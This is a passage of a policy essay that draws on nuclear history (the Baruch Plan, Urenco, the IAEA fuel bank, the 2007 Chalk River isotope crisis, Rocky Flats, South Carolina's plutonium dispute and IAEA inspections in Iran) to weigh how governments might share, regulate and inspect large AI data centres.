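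*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post from June 2026, blames much of the plan's failure on the American terms. The Soviets would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" that the United States would disarm later. The talks continued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. But better terms might have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may never have been willing to let foreigners run plants on Soviet soil.

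Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the challenge of the 1940s as preventing an arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy widely. The United States, which held the technology, wanted controls in place before it gave anything up, while the Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. An American government asked to move its AI data centres to neutral ground would probably also insist on controls first, as Baruch did. China would have good reason to object, as the Soviet Union did, and its chip industry would be growing while the two sides argued.

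### Shared enrichment plants and a fuel bank

Less ambitious schemes have lasted. In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to jointly develop gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. The resulting company, Urenco, has enrichment plants in all three countries and in New Mexico. It can share its technology with others only if a committee of the three governments agrees, and each government has a veto. In the late 1970s, the Dutch parliament used its country's position to hold up a contract with Brazil until the partners had sought stronger safeguards.

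No host country has tried to take over a Urenco plant. The company's structure may be part of the reason, since each partner has a plant at home and needs the others' cooperation. But the three countries are close allies and would probably have respected one another's property under almost any arrangement. Urenco is therefore only weak evidence that a similar company could restrain a government determined to break away, though it is good evidence that friendly governments can share a sensitive technology for half a century.

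Sharing the work also gave more people access to it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The New Mexico plant has tighter rules, under which its American hosts get the enriched uranium but can't see the design of the centrifuges. An AI partnership could work the same way if members used a model over the internet while its weights stayed encrypted. However, a member that can't examine the weights is less able to check the model.

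Iran had a different experience of shared ownership. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a multinational company with an enrichment plant in France. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and France disputed money and contracts, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A country that bought shares in a joint AI project but hosted none of its hardware would have a similar problem if it quarrelled with the host.

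The IAEA, the UN agency that inspects nuclear sites, runs a fuel bank for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. A country can buy from the bank if its safeguards record is good. The agency owns the bank's 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fuel one large power reactor, and keeps it at the Ulba plant in Kazakhstan, the factory that Project Sapphire had cleared of weapons-usable uranium in 1994. It opened the bank in 2017 and filled it in 2019, with about $150 million in donations.

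No country is known to have used the fuel bank, so nobody has tested whether the agency could deliver in a crisis. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the agreed transport routes cross Russia and China. A similar reserve for AI would suit countries that fear losing access to American AI models, as European organisations did in June 2026. It would have to be a guaranteed right to use part of a working data centre, because stored chips would be out of date within a few years. The data centre would preferably be in a country unlikely to join the same dispute.

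### The isotope reactor at Chalk River

In 2007 a fifty-year-old reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, made much of the world's supply of isotopes for medical scans. An MP told the House of Commons (2007) that its share was 70%, though most later estimates are between a third and a half. Hospitals can't stockpile the most important isotope, molybdenum-99, because it loses half its radioactivity every 66 hours.

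Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, ran the reactor. On 18 November it shut the reactor for maintenance that it expected to take five days, according to the US National Academies. Inspectors from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission then discovered that two cooling pumps were not connected to the emergency power supply, which is meant to keep water flowing after an earthquake. The reactor's licence required both connections, and AECL should have made them by the end of 2005.

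The Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009) sets out what happened next.

| Date in 2007 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 November | AECL proposes to restart with one pump connected, and the regulator replies that this needs a hearing and a change to the licence |
| 2 December | AECL drops the idea and decides to wait until it can connect both pumps |
| 7 December | AECL returns to the one-pump plan, and the regulator offers to speed up the hearing |
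| 8 December | The natural resources minister asks for an immediate hearing, but AECL has not yet applied |
| 9 December | AECL says it can submit its safety case by the 13th |
| 11 December | The regulator receives a cabinet directive to consider patients' health, and the government introduces a bill the same afternoon |
| 12 December | The bill becomes law |

The law allowed AECL to run the reactor for 120 days regardless of the licence conditions on the pumps. Parliament passed it a day before the date AECL had given for having its safety case ready. On 15 January 2008 the government removed Linda Keen as president of the regulator. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources' *Evidence* (2008), the committee had expected to hear from both Keen and the minister, but heard only from the minister when it met on 16 January.

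Keen challenged her removal as president and lost. The law let commission members keep their seats during "good behaviour", but the president held that post only as long as the government wanted. Keen resigned her seat on the commission in September 2008.

It is less clear that Parliament made the wrong decision about the reactor. Hospitals were already cancelling procedures. The regulator's staff told the House of Commons that connecting one pump would make a damaging accident about 100 times less likely, and connecting both, 1,000 times less likely. Keen later put the chance of fuel failure without the connections at one in a thousand. If that was a yearly figure, the chance over 120 days was about one in 3,000. AECL (2008) called her statement wrong and misleading.

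The government also had a legal point. World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator* reports the government's complaint that the commission had failed to use its power to act on its own initiative. The commission could amend a licence without waiting for an application. Keen answered that the law required operators to obey their licences under all circumstances. Rewriting a safety condition because a minister wanted a quick result would also have compromised the regulator's independence.

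The pumps were unconnected because of poor management. AECL had two years to do the work but had not even bought the equipment it needed, according to a statement to Parliament on openparliament.ca. The same statement describes two replacement reactors that had been built but could not make isotopes because of design and construction faults. NucNet's *Lessons Learned Report Into NRU Shutdown Outlines 15 Recommendations* reports that an independent review also faulted the licences for not specifying exactly which upgrades AECL had to install. The inspectors had only one big isotope reactor to watch, but that had not helped them notice the problem sooner.

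But bad management can't explain why Parliament overruled the regulator within two days. If other reactors had been able to fill the gap, a month's closure at Chalk River would only have embarrassed AECL. Because they couldn't, the regulator could keep the reactor shut only until patients began to suffer. Dependence on the reactor also gave AECL leverage, even though AECL had caused the problem.

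Parliament's exemption of the reactor from its licence worked as intended. The regulator resumed full oversight on 11 April 2008, the day after the 120 days ended (Dalton (2008), in *Canadian Regulators Resume Full Oversight Of Research Reactor*). But the exemption could not protect the supply of isotopes from a breakdown at the reactor, which leaked in May 2009 and closed for fifteen months. National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016) describes severe and protracted shortages in 2009 and 2010, when long unplanned shutdowns interrupted production.

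An AI regulator could face the same pressure if it tried to close a campus that hospitals or banks relied on. A law that lets the government dismiss the head of the regulator only for serious misconduct would help, and so would a rule that any political exemption must be public and expire by a fixed date. Spare capacity elsewhere would help more than either, because the regulator could then close the campus without causing an emergency.

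### Rocky Flats and the loss of weapon cores

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made nearly all the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons from the 1950s until 1989, at times more than 1,000 a year. By the 1980s no other plant could make them in quantity. The Department of Energy owned the site, set its production targets and largely regulated safety there itself.

On 6 June 1989, dozens of agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the plant for evidence of environmental crimes. The FBI had arranged a meeting about a supposed terrorist threat to get through the gates without warning the managers. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten offences and paid $18.5 million.

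Plutonium work continued after the raid until that November, when Energy Secretary James Watkins suspended it because of safety problems. He expected it to resume. In January 1992, with the Cold War over, President George H. W. Bush cancelled further production of the warhead that needed the cores, and the plant never made another core. The United States had no new cores for its stockpile until 2007, when Los Alamos began a run of about thirty.

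Concentrating production at Rocky Flats probably weakened oversight for decades. Officials who depended on one plant for every new warhead had a strong reason to tolerate its faults, and the plant did not close permanently after serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. Investigators from outside the DOE had to gather the evidence for a prosecution. But military secrecy and the DOE's role as its own regulator explain the weak oversight at least as well, since several weapons sites with counterparts elsewhere also had bad environmental records.

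The country could tolerate the closure because it had more than 20,000 warheads, and plutonium cores last for decades. Canada had no comparable reserve at Chalk River. AI companies likewise do some work that could withstand the closure of a facility and some that could not.

| Activity | What remains if the site closes for a month |
|---|---|
| Making medical isotopes | Almost nothing, because the isotopes decay |
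| Making weapon cores | The whole existing stock |
| Training AI models | All existing models, though competitors' may overtake them |
| Running AI models for users | Nothing, unless other sites have spare chips |

A regulator should therefore find it much easier to stop training than to stop a service. Stopping training is harder if a company trains models and runs services on one campus and only the company can separate them. A regulator could ask operators of the largest sites to put training on circuits and networks that officials can disconnect without interrupting service to hospitals or other essential users. This would be harder where the owner moves chips between training and services from day to day.

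American officials have since tried to avoid depending on a single plant. In 2018 they recommended making cores at both Los Alamos and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, partly so that one closure could not end production again. They accepted the cost of guarding a second plutonium factory, which is the same trade-off as in the earlier comparison of one site with ten.

### South Carolina's bargain over plutonium

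In 2002, as part of closing Rocky Flats, the DOE planned to send several tonnes of its plutonium to the Savannah River Site, where a new factory was meant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Governor Jim Hodges feared that the factory would never open and the plutonium would stay. He threatened to block the roads with state troopers and went to court, but federal judges ruled against him and the shipments went ahead.

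Later that year, Congress gave South Carolina more leverage by passing a law that set deadlines for the factory. After later amendments, the law required the DOE to remove a tonne of plutonium by the start of 2016 if it missed those deadlines, or else owe the state $1 million a day, up to $100 million a year, through 2021.

The factory's estimated cost rose from under $5 billion in 2007 to about $17 billion, and the DOE cancelled it in 2018 after spending billions. South Carolina had already sued in 2016. A federal judge ordered the DOE to remove one tonne of plutonium from the state, and the DOE secretly sent half a tonne of it to Nevada. Nevada was suing to prevent the shipment and learned only in January 2019 that it had already happened. South Carolina settled in August 2020 for $600 million, equal to six years of the maximum payments, and the DOE got until 2037 to remove the remaining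 9.5 tonnes.

Mismanagement of the factory caused the delay, but concentration made South Carolina's complaint serious, because so much plutonium had arrived at one site and no other site was ready to take it. The state could not regulate the plutonium or stop the shipments, since federal law overrode its authority. Its leverage came from a penalty that Congress had written into law. That leverage survived President Trump's 2025 order ending the plutonium disposal programme, which made an exception for the DOE's legal obligations to South Carolina.

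A state or allied country that hosts a giant AI campus might learn from both stages of the dispute. Physical possession gave Hodges little leverage when a higher government wanted the shipments to continue. A contract or statute with dates, automatic payments and a court to enforce them gave the state much more. An allied country would need to agree on the court in advance, because it couldn't ask Congress for a law and count on it never being repealed. Nevada's experience is a reason for the agreement to require notice to any place that might receive the chips or weights next. The money did not make the plutonium safer, however, and most of the plutonium was still there when the state was paid.

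### Inspection and attack in Iran

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's enriched uranium, which came from three declared plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. The agency estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% U-235, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg (98%) of it (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026)). If enriched further, the whole stock would be enough for about ten bombs.

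Monitoring was also cheap. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of the additional checks that Iran had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal and a related protocol at €10.4 million a year, less than the price of 500 Nvidia H100 chips. (Iran had stopped allowing many of these checks by then.)

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding more information.

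What inspectors could see after the strikes depended on whether a site had been a target.

| Declared facilities | Number | Access from June 2025 to February 2026 | Access from March to early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged in the June 2025 attacks | 8 | None | None |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | 1 | None | None |
| Undamaged in June 2025 | 13 | 12 of them at least once | Bushehr power station only |

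The only undamaged site that inspectors had not visited by February was a power station in early construction, which held no nuclear material. Everything else they could no longer monitor was at the bombed sites or the new plant. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), inspectors aim to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect a diversion within a month. By early December 2026, they had been unable to do so for nearly eighteen months.

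Satellite images were a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the agency couldn't tell what the vehicles were doing. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its inspections for a second time. By its June report, the only site it had visited since then was the Bushehr power station.

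The new enrichment plant is the clearest loss. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

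Western governments and Iran disagree about who is to blame for the halt in inspections at bombed nuclear sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November. Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim for the aggressor's actions, according to the state broadcaster PressTV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The IAEA condemns attacks on nuclear sites but says that Iran's duty to admit inspectors can't depend on whether threats against it have ended.

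The difference between damaged and undamaged sites suggests that inspectors lost a lot of knowledge because of the bombing, but doesn't prove it, because the attackers chose the sites with the most sensitive material, which Iran also had the most reason to hide. Inspectors might have lost some of that knowledge anyway, since Iran had been restricting them for years. They had not seen its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and the day before the bombing the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. But inspectors were due to visit the Isfahan plant on 13 June, and would very probably have learned its location.

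The enrichment plants were easy to inspect and easy to bomb because there were so few of them. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three working plants within twelve days, but the uranium may have survived. All 440.9 kg of it would weigh about 650 kg in the gas compound that centrifuges use, so one lorry could carry it. The attacks also left overseers with poor knowledge of a programme they had known well.

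AI chips would be harder to lose track of than nuclear material. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 100,000 of the chips would weigh more than 1,600 tonnes and fill about 80 large lorries. Satellite images might well show such a convoy, and the chips would be useless until somebody built a new site with enough power. Model weights would be much easier to lose track of, because somebody could carry away a copy before an attack. Inspectors might still find most of the chips after an attack on a campus, but they would have no way of knowing who had the model.

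Iran's secrecy since the bombing fits the earlier objection that deterrence by sabotage gives governments a reason to hide their sites. An agreement could reduce this problem by forbidding attacks on sites open to inspectors and by setting out in advance how inspectors would return after an attack. The IAEA and Iran had to negotiate that procedure in Cairo after the bombing, and their agreement lasted ten weeks.
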